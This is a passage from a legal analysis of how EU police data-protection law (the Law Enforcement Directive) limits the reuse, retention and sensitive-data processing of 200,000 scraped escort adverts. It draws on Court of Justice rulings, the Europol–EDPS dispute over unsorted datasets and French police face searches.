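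They also argue that Article 4(2) of the Directive is stricter than the GDPR when a statute authorises the reuse. This is partly right, because police must show that the reuse is necessary and proportionate for the particular new purpose. However, the GDPR also requires, in Article 6(4), that a law permitting an otherwise incompatible reuse be necessary and proportionate, so the difference is smaller than they suggest.

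The American law professor Paul Ohm argued in 2014 that the traditional rules of limited purposes, notice and choice are too weak to protect privacy on their own, because big data "empowers through surprise". Mark MacCarthy wants looser rules, and would largely replace limits on secondary use with risk assessments, algorithm tests and audits. De Hert and Sajfert concede that analysts often can't state a purpose more specific than finding patterns in the data.

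But investigators can specify a purpose without knowing what they will find. The invented unit can say that it is looking for adverts posted by the same person without knowing which adverts will match. If it later notices that the same data predict unpaid tax, it needs authority for that use. Article 8 of the Charter expressly requires specified purposes, so audits could support that requirement but not replace it. Finck and Biega, in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, write that data-driven systems, such as those that personalise recommendations, could technically work with much less data than they now use. They studied systems under the GDPR, so this is only indirect evidence about police software.

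De Hert and Sajfert's reading fits the text well, and C-180/21, decided a year after they wrote, supports it on reuse within criminal law. It is less convincing as an assurance that the balance works in practice, because it depends on good national laws, which they admit are often unclear or imprecise. They answer that people can challenge a bad law in court, but few of the people in the 200,000 adverts will know they have anything to challenge. Germany's Constitutional Court is stricter, allowing reuse only if police could lawfully have collected the data anew for the second purpose by equally intrusive means.

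### Pooling the data and limiting their use

An older approach lets police pool their data but restricts how analysts may use it. Europol, the EU's police agency, once kept 23 separate analysis files, each with its own purpose. Analysts saw only some of the data and could miss links, so the agency merged the files into two, one for serious and organised crime and one for counter-terrorism. Analysts could then reach everything in a merged file, but each analysis had to serve a specific, predefined purpose.

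The invented unit could do the same with adverts and police records. Before each search, an officer would enter the offence under investigation and a case number, and the software would show only the matching entries. Article 25 of the LED already requires automated systems to log who consulted data and why, so a supervisor could check the searches afterwards. Searching the records together would help an officer discover that a trafficker's phone number appears in a robbery case, a link the officer might miss if the records were in separate databases.

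The drawback is that the pool contains everyone's data, including data on people who never become relevant to a case. The European Court of Human Rights treats systematic storage as an interference in itself, so the pool must be justified even if its use is limited. A security breach would also expose far more people than a leak from one small case file.

Limits on how data may be used are also easier to relax once the data have been pooled. In 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees Europol, ordered the agency to sort or erase large datasets because Europol had not established which categories of people they concerned. A few months later, EU legislators changed Europol's rules so that it could keep processing some of the data. According to EDRi's summary report on the study by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues, the new rules let Europol hold unsorted data for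 up to 18 months, or longer in justified cases, to sort them.

The EDPS challenged the change in court, arguing that it had undone the EDPS's decision. According to Alexandersson's critical post on a Swedish digital-rights blog, *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* (2026), the Court of Justice dismissed the action in November 2026 because the change did not directly affect the EDPS's own legal position. The Court did not decide whether the change was lawful. Separate rules govern Europol, so the Court was not interpreting the LED, but the case shows how a legislature can widen permitted uses of data after they have been collected.

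A technical barrier is harder to ignore than an instruction to analysts. In September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar suggested that states could, under strict conditions, require telecoms companies to retain everyone's traffic and location data. The companies would have to keep the categories of data in "genuinely watertight" separation throughout the retention period so that nobody could combine them, according to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), a press release on the Belgian case C-661/24. He found that the Belgian law did not require this. His opinion does not bind the Court and concerns telecoms data. The invented unit would find it difficult to follow the same rule if it applied to police platforms, because the unit's software works by combining phone numbers, photographs and places.

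### Three reuses of the adverts

#### A phone number matched to a drugs file

Suppose a phone number from a suspicious group of adverts also appears in a drugs file. Checking the number uses the drugs squad's data to detect human trafficking, and telling the drugs squad about the match uses the advert data to investigate drugs. National law must authorise both uses. If it does, a check on one number already linked to suspected trafficking should be easy to justify. The software could first show only that a match exists and who is in charge of the file, and the trafficking unit could then ask for more if needed.

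Searching for every number in the 200,000 adverts in every drugs file is much harder to defend. The files may contain the numbers of witnesses and of neighbours who called the police. Recital 27 supports links between "different criminal offences detected", but the police have detected no offence behind most of the adverts. Even after a genuine match, the drugs squad would need more than the fact that a suspected dealer had a woman's number to justify seeing her travel pattern and reviews.

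#### Adverts kept for future cases

"Future cases" is not a specified purpose, because nobody can judge whether an advert is necessary for an investigation that does not yet exist. The unit may keep adverts that belong to an open trafficking inquiry and later reuse them in another investigation under Article 4(2), but that provision doesn't allow it to keep the rest in case they become useful.

Police could object that an advert that looks harmless today may be the only record of where a trafficker held someone two years ago. This objection is serious because adverts disappear from websites. It would support a law that let police store adverts for a limited period to detect a defined kind of trafficking, with strict conditions for later searches. Article 4(3) also allows archiving and scientific or statistical use for criminal-law purposes, subject to safeguards. A police study of how traffickers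 move between cities might qualify, but officers could not use the research copy to find leads on individuals. Using the adverts to train a model would need its own justification.

#### Results passed to immigration or tax officials

Deciding whether someone may stay in the country or how much tax they owe is ordinarily not a criminal-law task, so Article 9(1) of the LED requires a law authorising the unit to share its results, and the GDPR applies to the new use. In a 2022 case, the Court of Justice applied the GDPR to a request by Latvia's tax authority for a classified-advertising website's data about people selling cars. An investigation into criminal tax fraud, or into illegal entry where that is a crime, could remain under the LED. The EDPB reports that supervisory authorities want a clearer boundary between the two laws, especially for large EU databases used for both border control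 and policing.

De Hert and Sajfert argue that bringing the data under the GDPR protects people, because the recipient must treat it as newly collected and normally inform them. But states can restrict the duty to inform people, so a woman may have no sign that police copied her adverts until she gets a letter from the tax office.

Even a clear statute might not justify the transfer. *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona* (2023), in Case C-162/22, addresses whether Lithuanian authorities could use telecoms data from a criminal investigation in an inquiry into official misconduct. The Court later ruled that they could not use data obtained to fight serious crime for that less important aim. The ruling rests on telecoms privacy law, so it applies to adverts only by analogy, but it supports an argument that police should not collect data to fight trafficking and then use them to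 collect unpaid tax.

Passing the ranked list to immigration officials would be especially hard to defend, because the unit considers the people near the top most likely to be victims. A migrant who expects deportation is also less likely to ask the police for help. If officers have identified one victim and she wants a residence permit, they have a much better reason to send her details to the immigration office, and they can leave out her adverts, her score and everyone else's data.

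## How much data may police take in, and how long may they keep it?

Sending the immigration office only one victim's details is an example of data minimisation. The principle also applies earlier, when the invented unit decides what to copy. Article 4(1)(c) of the LED requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive" for the purpose. Data are adequate if they are good enough for the job. A phone number with two digits missing, for example, is inadequate. Data are relevant if they help with the purpose, so a client's opinion of the room is irrelevant when the unit is trying to identify who posted an advert. Even relevant data can be excessive, for example if the unit copies ten years of adverts to find out who is advertising this month.

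### Is "not excessive" weaker than "necessary"?

The GDPR's version of the principle requires data to be "limited to what is necessary" rather than "not excessive". De Hert and Sajfert think this difference matters a great deal. The phrase "not excessive" dates from the Council of Europe's 1981 data-protection convention, and EU legislators kept it for the police when they tightened the rule for everyone else. On De Hert and Sajfert's reading, a company must show what it did to use as little data as possible, while a police force may work "with less precision" so long as the dataset isn't excessive. They accept that even the looser wording rules out mass collection "just in case". Cécile de Terwangne, whose GDPR commentary they cite, thinks the change in wording should have no substantial effect.

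The Court of Justice has since come close to de Terwangne's view. In *NG v Direktor na Glavna direktsia ‘Natsionalna politsia’* (2024), case C-118/22, it read Article 4(1)(c) as the ordinary principle of data minimisation, citing an earlier judgment on the GDPR in support. Under *JH v Policejní prezidium* (2025), case C-57/23, processing data that are not sensitive is necessary if police cannot reasonably achieve the purpose just as effectively by means that restrict people's rights less.

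Article 8 of the LED also allows processing only to the extent that a police task requires it, and Article 20 requires systems to process, by default, only the data necessary for each purpose. A dataset that was "not excessive" but unnecessary would therefore still be unlawful. Police keep some leeway, which comes more from the nature of investigations than from the wording. An investigator often cannot tell at the start which facts will matter, and the words "just as effectively" mean that the unit need not switch to a method that finds fewer victims.

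How much data the unit may copy depends largely on how it describes its purpose. The judgment in *JH* also settled that an objective in Article 8 is a general aim, such as detecting crime, and a purpose is the "specific and real" aim of the processing. Police must measure minimisation against the purpose. If the purpose is to find every group of escort adverts placed by the same poster, copying every advert is necessary almost by definition. If it is to find adverts connected with twelve phone numbers that victims gave the police, the unit could start from those numbers and copy only adverts that share a number, photograph or text with them.

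The unit would reply that the narrower search finds only networks the police already know about. That is a good argument if the aim is to find unknown victims, but the unit should support it with evidence, such as a comparison of both methods in one city. Even if a search is necessary for a broad purpose, a court can still find it disproportionate if the interference is too serious relative to the importance of the aim.

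### Time limits and separate groups

Article 4(1)(e) of the LED lets police keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. Article 5 requires states to set appropriate time limits for erasing the data or for periodically reviewing whether police still need them, and to adopt procedures that make officers keep to those limits. According to *NG*, storing data interferes with people's rights even if the data are not sensitive, are never used and cause nobody any inconvenience. The unit therefore can't justify keeping an old copy of a website by saying that nobody has opened it.

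Article 16 requires police to erase data when storing it is no longer necessary. Police instead restrict the processing if someone disputes the data's accuracy and nobody can establish who is right, or if the data must be kept as evidence. They may then use the data only for the purpose that prevented erasure.

Article 6 also requires police to distinguish between suspects, convicted people, victims and others. The Court explained in *JH* that this duty is meant to avoid interfering equally with everyone's rights regardless of their criminal status. For instance, a force might let more officers see a suspect's file than a witness's. The duty applies only "where applicable and as far as possible", and its extent depends on the purpose of the processing and on whether police can tell the groups apart.

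All three rules are hard to follow when a tool must read everything first. The unit cannot tell which adverts are relevant until the software has compared them, so it starts with a copy that is mostly irrelevant. An advert with no match today may match one that appears next month, which makes it hard to choose a deletion date. Officers also cannot separate victims from exploiters before they know who posted what.

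None of this makes a first reading unlawful in itself, but it is much easier to defend if the unit uses it only to sort the data, finishes quickly and then deletes what it doesn't need.

### A witness who lied and a deputy minister

The Bulgarian man in *NG* had failed to tell the truth as a witness. During the investigation, police entered him in their records with his fingerprints, photograph and a DNA sample. A court gave him a one-year suspended sentence in 2016. In March 2020 he gained legal rehabilitation, which in Bulgaria erases a conviction after a period without further offences. He then asked the police to delete his entry. They refused because rehabilitation was not on the statutory list of grounds for deletion. In practice, the police would keep the data of anyone with a final conviction for an intentional offence subject to public prosecution until that person died.

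The Court accepted that such records can be useful after a sentence has ended, because they may link a person to another crime or clear him of it. But the Bulgarian rule covered offences that varied widely in seriousness, and not everyone convicted of them is equally likely to reoffend. The Court held that EU law does not allow a state to keep all these people's data until death without either a periodic review or a right to erasure once storage is unnecessary. It added that rehabilitation does not by itself make the record unnecessary, but can indicate a lower risk of reoffending and so justify a shorter storage period.

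The man in *JH* was a Czech deputy minister who had used his influence to get a subsidy for an association he knew did not qualify, according to MediaLaws' *Case C-57/23 (Policejní presidium)*. In 2016, police took his fingerprints, photographs and a cheek swab for a DNA profile despite his objections. He received a suspended sentence the next year. A Prague court later ordered the police to erase the data because his offence was relatively minor and he was unlikely to reoffend, and the police appealed.

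Czech law set no maximum storage period but required police to check at least every three years whether they still needed the data. The Court of Justice held that a state need not set a maximum, even for fingerprints and DNA, if it sets appropriate intervals for review and police check at each review whether further storage is strictly necessary. It also allowed the law to let police collect such data from anyone accused or suspected of an intentional offence, provided the purpose of collection did not require police to treat accused people and suspects differently and officers still had to respect data minimisation and strict necessity.

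Wahl (2026), in *ECJ*, a note in the criminal-law journal *eucrim*, describes this as permission for "indefinite storage" subject to regular review. The phrase could mislead, because the judges distinguished storage with no fixed maximum from storage with no limit in time. Taken together, the two judgments require more of a review than a date in a calendar:

- Police must be able to erase the data at the review, and must do so if they no longer need them.
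- They consider the individual case, including how serious the offence was, the person's record and any link with other proceedings.
- They review the data within a reasonable time if the person's criminal status changes in a relevant way, for example after an acquittal.
- If the person goes to court, police must prove that storage is necessary. They may use unpublished internal rules to decide, but they can't rely on those rules as proof.

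The LED sets a stricter test for the biometric and genetic data in both men's files than for a phone number in an advert, which has to pass only the ordinary necessity test. But both men had been convicted, and most people in the 200,000 adverts have given the police far less reason to keep anything about them. It would be strange if the unit could keep an independent sex worker's adverts for longer than a convicted man's record.

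The review the Court describes also doesn't work well for bulk data. An officer can assess one convicted person's file every three years, but nobody will assess 200,000 adverts one by one, and after three years many of the phone numbers will belong to different people. Article 5 lets states choose between review and erasure, and automatic erasure on a fixed date is more realistic for adverts that no officer has linked to a crime.

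### Europol and the data it could not sort

The longest European dispute about unsorted police data concerns Europol. The agency's rules on minimisation and storage limitation are similar to the LED's, but its rules on whose data it may hold are stricter. Article 6 of the LED gives examples of categories of people, whereas the Europol Regulation of 2016 contained a closed list: suspects and convicted people, likely future offenders, their contacts and associates, victims, witnesses and informants. Europol generally could not store data about anyone else.

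In April 2019 Europol's executive director told the agency's supervisor, the EDPS, about major compliance problems with large datasets. After an inquiry, the EDPS (2020) found that national police had begun to send whole datasets instead of selected information. Europol also collected some datasets from open sources. Many of the datasets were too big for the agency's normal analysis system, and staff often did not know what was in them until an analyst extracted something. Forensic experts made a series of smaller, more refined copies and kept them so they could return to them with a new lead or show a court where the evidence came from.

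Some of the datasets concerned a known suspect. Others were what the EDPS called "extensive lists of indiscriminate data". These were mostly about people with no connection to crime, and Europol cross-checked the lists to find those who might have taken part in a series of attacks. The 200,000 adverts resemble these lists much more than the contents of a suspect's laptop.

The EDPS concluded that Europol was very likely keeping data for years about people whose data it had no right to process. Police across the EU could wrongly link those people to crime, which could affect their families, jobs and freedom to travel. In September 2020 the EDPS formally admonished Europol but did not order it to delete the data, because it thought Europol was better placed to reduce the risks without damaging its own work. The EDPS (2020) told the parliamentary group that scrutinises Europol that the problem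 was structural and that it had never admonished anyone before.

Europol responded with a plan to label unsorted datasets, limit access to the staff who sorted them, and review every quarter whether it still needed them. It would not set a final deletion date, and in June 2021 it told the EDPS that a standard retention period would hamper live investigations.

The EDPS then set time limits in its *Decision on the retention by Europol of datasets lacking Data Subject Categorisation* (2022), which it signed on 21 December 2021 and sent to Europol in January 2022. Europol had six months from receipt to sort each new dataset into the permitted groups, and twelve months to sort the datasets it already held. It had to erase any data that remained unsorted. Europol could not use a dataset for anything else until it had finished sorting it, and it had to report on its progress every three months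 for a year.

#### Europol's case and the supervisor's

Europol argued that the regulation plainly allowed it to analyse data, and that analysis includes reducing and filtering the data. It said national authorities had collected the data in lawful investigations. It considered six months too short for the volume of seized devices and intercepted messages it received. It added that a name that looked irrelevant might become important when new information arrived, and that criminal networks commonly operate for more than ten years. It also asked the EDPS to wait, because legislators were already negotiating new rules. In the meantime, it offered to delete unsorted data after twelve months, or eighteen in justified cases, except where it was supporting a specific investigation.

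A single investigation can yield hundreds of phones, and the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) estimates that analysing one phone with partly automated tools can take up to three days. Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, called the potential risk of the European Data Protection Supervisor's order limiting Europol's data collection "huge", according to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022).

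The EDPS accepted that Europol needed time to sort the data but objected that it had no deadline, which let analysts go back to the same dataset for years whenever a lead came up. The 2016 regulation allowed Europol to process data only about certain groups of people and made no exception for data it had not yet sorted. People also faced greater risk once their data went from national police to Europol, which could compare it with information from many countries.

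The EDPS had the better argument on the text of the old regulation. A closed list does little to limit an agency that can keep everyone else's data for as long as an investigation lasts. The six-month limit is easier to question, because the EDPS borrowed it from a provision that gave Europol six months to decide whether incoming data were relevant to its tasks at all. Relevance is usually easier to judge than each person's role in a crime. Civil-society groups thought the order exposed something much worse than a disagreement over deadlines. EDRi's *The EU's own 'Snowden Scandal'* (2022) compared Europol's holdings to the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed.

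#### The law changes

Regulation 2022/991 came into force less than six months after the EDPS sent its order, and permitted much of what the EDPS had criticised. The amended rules still require Europol to sort people into groups, but they give it more time and require the sorting only "where applicable and as far as possible", the same phrase as in the LED.

| | Time to sort a new dataset | Data for a specific investigation |
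|---|---|---|
| Europol's practice before the order | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| EDPS order | 6 months | Same limit |
| Europol's offer of October 2021 | 12 months, or 18 in justified cases | As long as Europol supports the investigation |
| Regulation 2022/991 | 18 months, or up to 36 in justified cases | Europol may analyse unsorted data where necessary to support an ongoing investigation |

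The law therefore gave Europol more time than it had asked for a few months earlier, but during the 18 or 36 months Europol may process the data only to complete the sorting. The exception for ongoing investigations is wider because it lets Europol analyse data about people outside the listed groups.

The most controversial provisions were Articles 74a and 74b. *General Court* (Wahl, 2023) explained that they let member states authorise Europol, after the fact, to process large datasets those states had shared before the new law. The EDPS challenged the provisions in court in September 2022. According to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*, it objected that they retroactively legalised data storage and threatened its independence.

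The case depended on whether the EDPS was entitled to bring it. In September 2023 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, ruled that it was not, because the provisions did not directly affect the EDPS's own legal position (summarised in the CJEU's *Order of the General Court in Case T-578/22* (2023)). An Advocate General sided with the EDPS on this point in May 2025, according to Riehle's *AG*. The Court of Justice nevertheless dismissed the case in November 2026, according to Alexandersson's blog post, so it remains open whether legislators may approve a police database that a supervisor has already found unlawful. Someone whose data were in one of the old datasets might raise the question in another case, but would first have to find out that Europol had their data.

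#### What Europol did with the extra time

The Commission's evaluation of December 2025, COM(2025) 752, found that the new powers had not led to a large influx of unsorted data. Member states sent 653 contributions without categories in 2023 and 597 in 2024, less than 1% of the contributions that Europol accepted from them. Europol always finished sorting within 18 months and never used the longer period. It relied on the exception for ongoing investigations once in 2024. The Commission found no evidence that the new powers had harmed fundamental rights, and Europol's fundamental rights officer received no complaints in his first two years.

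These figures are reassuring about how often Europol uses its powers, but less so about how many people are affected. A contribution can be a single report or the contents of a server, so 1% of contributions may contain data on far more than 1% of the people. The lack of complaints proves little, because hardly anyone knows that Europol holds their data. The Commission had also proposed the law it was assessing, and it based its finding on what it called limited use so far. The published figures don't settle the old argument about deadlines either, because they don't show how many datasets took longer than six months to sort.

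Europol and six states had the opposite complaint, that sorting people into groups was still a heavy administrative burden. Five states thought Europol was applying the data-protection rules too cautiously under the supervisor's guidance.

In June 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the Europol Regulation, in COM(2026) 580. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) keep the list of permitted groups. If an analysis shows that a person belongs in a different group, Europol could process only the data allowed for that group and would have to delete the rest. In the document that explains why the EU should act, the Commission sums up the reactions to its own plans. It reports broad agreement among member states and police that Europol needs stronger powers to process information. Those consulted saw legal and procedural limits on data processing as an obstacle,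 but also wanted any new powers to respect data-protection rights. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve a new regulation, and the 2022 rules apply until one takes effect.

The dispute is useful to a national police unit mainly as a source of practical safeguards. The LED does not give the hypothetical unit six or 18 months to sort its adverts, but the unit could copy the measures Europol and the EDPS agreed on: labelling unsorted data, letting only a few people open it and keeping it out of general police searches.

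### The adverts, field by field

In the Alabama method, the software links adverts through their texts, photo codes and contact details. Police need a separate reason to collect anything else on the page.

| Part of the advert | Does linking need it? | What the unit could do |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number or email address | Yes | Replace it with a code that still matches |
| Text | Yes, especially to compare writing style | Mask names and contact details before analysts see it |
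| Photographs | The photo code is enough to find copies | Lock the pictures away and open them only to check a link |
| Date | Useful, and necessary for deletion | Keep it |
| City | Not usually | Store only the region until a group shows signs of trafficking |
| Hair and eye colour, rates | No | Do not extract them |
| Client reviews | No | Do not copy them |

Phone numbers are the easiest part to protect. The software can replace each number with a code, always the same one for the same number, and link adverts without showing the number to anybody. An ordinary code offers little protection, because a country has few enough phone numbers for a computer to try them all. The unit should therefore add a secret key and give it to someone outside the team, who could convert numbers from police files in the same way so that the unit could still look for matches. The codes remain personal data,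 because the key can be used to trace them to a person. This technique is called pseudonymisation, and Article 20 of the LED names it as a way to put minimisation into practice.

If masked numbers produce the same links as visible ones, the unit has no good reason to show analysts the visible numbers. The necessity test's requirements for photographs are less clear. A photo code finds copies of a picture, but not different pictures of the same hotel room. If the unit can show that comparing rooms finds networks it would otherwise miss, it may keep the pictures for that purpose. It would still have to consider whether software could first cut out the people in them.

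Masking also causes mistakes. Posters who want to avoid detection may write a phone number partly in words, and the software may fail to recognise it. An officer who suspects that the tool has wrongly linked two strangers needs to see the originals to check. That justifies keeping a locked copy of the full advert for a short time, with a record of everyone who opens it, but not giving every analyst the full text from the start.

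The reviews are different because the unit can leave them on the website. They contain data about clients as well as the woman, and the linking software doesn't use them. If officers later open an investigation into a particular group of adverts, they can collect the reviews for that group, provided they have a legal basis. Some may have disappeared by then, but the chance that a review will one day be useful does not justify copying them all.

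#### When should the unit delete adverts?

Neither the LED nor the Court of Justice sets a number of days, so the unit has to work one out from its purpose. It could start by measuring how many days apart linked adverts are usually posted. Suppose 95% of confirmed links join adverts posted within 60 days of each other. If new adverts arrive at a steady rate, keeping unmatched ones for a year instead of 60 days would mean holding about six times as much data to gain at most the remaining 5% of links, and the unit would need a very good reason to do that. The measurement would also have to cover a long enough period, because a two-month sample cannot include links between adverts posted four months apart.

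On those invented figures, the software should delete an unmatched advert after 60 days, along with its photo code and coded phone number. It should delete any backup copy as soon as the backup system allows. The six-month limit that the EDPS set for Europol would be hard to justify here. Europol had to make sense of data from seized devices in many formats, whereas the unit chose which websites to copy and can compare new adverts within hours.

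Adverts that the software has linked to each other should be deleted on the same date as unmatched ones, unless an officer has looked at the group and recorded a specific reason to suspect trafficking. Independent sex workers often post the same advert many times, so the software will link most of their adverts. If every new match restarted the retention period, the unit would hold the longest records on the women who advertise most regularly, whether or not anyone exploits them.

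Once an officer has done so, the unit should record whether each person in the group appears to be a suspect, a possible victim or someone else, and correct that label as the investigation develops. It can then keep the relevant adverts under the rules for that case. If the officer finds nothing suspicious, the unit should delete the group at once. Otherwise a false alarm would leave someone with a longer police record than a person the software never flagged.

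Deletion can destroy evidence that the police or a defendant may need. Suppose the unit accuses a man of controlling a woman's adverts, but an advert from before they met shows that she already wrote in the same style. If the software has deleted that advert as harmless, he might not be able to prove that she did. Article 16(3) lets police keep data that they need as evidence, but only if someone has identified it as evidence. It can't justify storing every advert in case a future defendant asks for one. When the unit opens an investigation, it should preserve all the adverts it still holds that might concern the people involved, including those that weaken its suspicion, and prevent their use for any other purpose.

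## When may a tool process faces, ethnicity or details of a person's sex life?

Ordinary necessity is not enough for much of what an escort advert contains. In Article 10 of the LED, the European Union set a stricter test for special categories of data, which are:

- data that show a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophy of life, or that they belong to a trade union;
- genetic data, and biometric data that police process to identify one particular person;
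- data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation.

Police may process such data only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards. They also need one of three grounds: EU or national law authorises the processing, the processing protects someone's vital interests, or the person has manifestly made the data public. Article 8 also applies, so police need a basis in law even when they rely on the second or third ground.

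The vital-interests ground suits emergencies. If a photograph shows a woman with fresh injuries, an officer could rely on this ground to look for her that night, but it can't justify copying the adverts of thousands of people who are in no danger.

The directive leaves the choice of safeguards largely open. Recital 37 suggests stricter rules on which staff see the data and a ban on passing them on. Hamburg's law adds separate processing, pseudonymisation and special deadlines for reviewing whether to erase the data, according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues. But these are only examples from which the police choose, and the people concerned can't find out which safeguards they chose.

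### Which parts of an advert are sensitive?

A typical escort advert lists sexual services and may say whether the worker sees men, women or couples. It may also describe her as Thai or Latina, or mention a recent test for infections. Reviews describe the sex lives of clients. Article 10 covers data about a person's sex life without mentioning private relationships, and exposure can harm the worker just as much when the sex is work. Both points weigh against an objection a police lawyer could raise, that an advert describes a job and reveals nothing about the worker's private sex life.

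Software can also infer sensitive facts that nobody wrote down. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that publishing data that let readers deduce someone's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. Under a Lithuanian anti-corruption law, heads of bodies that received public money had to declare their interests, and an ethics commission was to publish most of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it.

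The judges held that data "concerning" sex life include deductions, just as data "revealing" ethnic origin do. They refused to require a more direct link for sex life because that would weaken the protection. They were interpreting the GDPR and the law before it, but Article 10 of the LED uses the same two words for the same purpose, so the ruling very probably applies to police as well. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), another GDPR case, the Court added that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct. If the unit's software wrongly infers that a woman sells sex, the unit has still processed sensitive data about her.

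A wrong inference about someone can stay in police files for years. In 1993, police in Geneva found that Sabrina Khelifi was carrying visiting cards on which a woman in her late thirties offered to meet a man for a drink. They recorded her as a prostitute, though she denied being one. In *Khelifi v. Switzerland* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found that keeping the word in police files for years, on the basis of a vague allegation, violated her right to private life.

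The wide reading is awkward because police might have to pass the strict test just to keep a list of witnesses, whose surnames and photographs often suggest ethnic origin. Courts may eventually set a limit for such cases, but it would hardly help the unit. A phone number on its own is subject only to the ordinary test, but its presence in a database that contains nothing but escort adverts reveals that someone probably sells sex. The unit should assume that the strict test applies to the whole database.

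A photograph of a face becomes biometric data when software turns the face into a template, a set of numbers it can compare with other templates. The Alabama tool's photo codes describe the whole picture, so they are not face templates. Writing style is harder to classify. The LED's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, and a linking model turns someone's spelling and punctuation habits into numbers. Estimating that two adverts have the same unknown poster probably falls short of identifying a particular person, but matching an advert to a named suspect's messages comes much closer.

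### The Bulgarian police records

The Court of Justice explained strict necessity in a case about a Bulgarian woman, V.S. Investigators accused her and three others of taking part in a criminal organisation that evaded value added tax. The police asked to take her fingerprints, a photograph and a DNA sample, and she refused. Bulgarian law required police to collect all three from anyone accused of an intentional offence subject to public prosecution, a category that covers most offences in the criminal code. When the police asked a court to compel her, they sent it only the formal accusation and her written refusal.

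In case C-205/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in January 2023 that a law may not make such collection automatic. It noted that the Commission's original proposal for the LED had not required strict necessity. Legislators had added the requirement later, so they clearly wanted more than the ordinary test. Under the judgment, police have to answer three questions:

1. Is the purpose specific enough for someone to judge what it requires?
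2. Could the police achieve it just as effectively by less intrusive means, including data that are not sensitive? In V.S.'s case, the Bulgarian court had to check whether ordinary identity details would be enough.
3. Is the aim important enough, given the seriousness of the offence and the circumstances?

The Bulgarian law failed because it didn't require anyone to ask these questions. By the time police accuse someone, they already have evidence of the offence and may not need biometric data to prove it. V.S.'s DNA would probably not have helped to prove a tax offence. Her data might help to solve other crimes, depending on factors such as the gravity of the offence, its links with other proceedings and her criminal record.

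Bulgaria's legislation had also cited the GDPR's article on sensitive data instead of the LED's. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained the difference in its press release on the case, *The systematic collection of biometric and genetic data of any accused person* (2023). The GDPR contains a general ban on processing such data, with a list of exceptions, whereas the LED allows processing only where strictly necessary. The wrong citation did not invalidate the law, provided it was clear which set of rules applied.

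The Bulgarian court then asked whether it could solve the problem by obtaining the whole case file and assessing strict necessity itself. In *Ministerstvo na vatreshnite raboti* (2024), case C-80/23, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it could not. The police must make the assessment, and a judge cannot make up for a law that doesn't oblige them to. The judge would in any case see only the cases of people who refused, so anyone who agreed to give fingerprints would have no protection. Even a judge's approval of the whole project would therefore not replace the unit's own written assessment.

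Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, Bulgaria had not proposed any amendment in response to the two judgments and its police were still collecting the data systematically.

### Reasons for each person: the *Comdribus* case

French police detained a climate activist who had taken part in an unauthorised demonstration in Paris. He told them who he was but refused to be fingerprinted or photographed, or to unlock his phone. He was later acquitted of the charges about the demonstration and the phone but fined €300 for refusing the fingerprints and photograph, according to eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics*.

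In case C-371/24, decided on 19 March 2026, the Court of Justice held that a reasonable suspicion does not by itself make collecting biometric data strictly necessary. According to *CJEU Case C-371/24 / Judgment* (2026), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), the law must define specific and concrete purposes, and police must assess each case and give sufficient reasons. People need those reasons to decide whether to go to court, so a later hearing cannot replace them. A state may still punish someone for refusing if the collection was strictly necessary and the penalty is proportionate.

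Four months earlier, in *JH*, the Court had accepted that a law could allow collection from anyone suspected of an intentional offence. The two rulings are compatible if the law may cover a wide group but the police must still decide person by person whether to collect. According to MediaLaws, the Court also suggested in *JH* that police use only the parts of a DNA sample that don't reveal ethnicity. The unit could treat photographs similarly, since it can recognise a copied picture without measuring the face in it.

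Having to give individual reasons is a serious problem for bulk tools, because the unit cannot write them for 200,000 adverts that nobody has read. A government could argue that these cases concerned compulsory fingerprinting and DNA sampling, and that public adverts don't call for a separate decision about each person. That argument is reasonable for storing an advert's text for a few weeks, but much weaker for face templates, because they are biometric data, the kind for which the Court requires individual assessment.

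### French face searches

France's criminal-records database, the TAJ, holds files on suspects, victims and witnesses. Officers can compare a face from a camera, a phone or the internet with the suspects' photographs. The database held 8 million of these photographs in 2018, and police ran 375,000 face searches in 2019, according to *FRANCE* (2022), a statement by La Quadrature du Net, the campaign group that challenged the searches in court.

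The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected the challenge in April 2022. It reasoned that officers could not compare images by hand when the database contained several million suspects, so automated comparison could be absolutely necessary to find offenders. La Quadrature du Net calls this circular, because the police created a database too large for people to search and then used its size to justify searching it by machine. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues object that the court drew no real distinction between strict and ordinary necessity, and say that French courts come close to treating usefulness as enough.

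The best defence of the Conseil d'État's ruling is that some searches cannot realistically be done by hand. If a camera records a murderer whom no witness can name, hiring more officers would not help much, because no realistic number of them could compare one face with 8 million others. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in C-184/20 that a lack of resources can never justify interfering with fundamental rights, but that case concerned an ethics commission that needed more staff to check declarations. The Conseil d'État also ruled nine months before C-205/21, and it left judges and the CNIL, the French supervisory authority, to deal with misuse in individual cases.

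However, this defence justifies searching for the murderer and perhaps other serious offenders. It does not justify running more than 1,000 searches a day regardless of the offence. Police need software to make a comparison that is impossible by hand, but they must still explain why they need the comparison. The Conseil d'État's reliance on later checks is also hard to reconcile with C-80/23 and *Comdribus*, which require police to make the assessment themselves. *Comdribus* concerned rules for storing data in the same database, according to Digital Watch's *EU court challenges French police data practices*. French police may therefore have to justify both adding a suspect's photograph and later searching it by face.

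The unit could make the same mistake as the Conseil d'État by assuming that it is strictly necessary to process everything in 200,000 adverts just because its officers can't read them by hand.

### Has the person "manifestly made public" the data?

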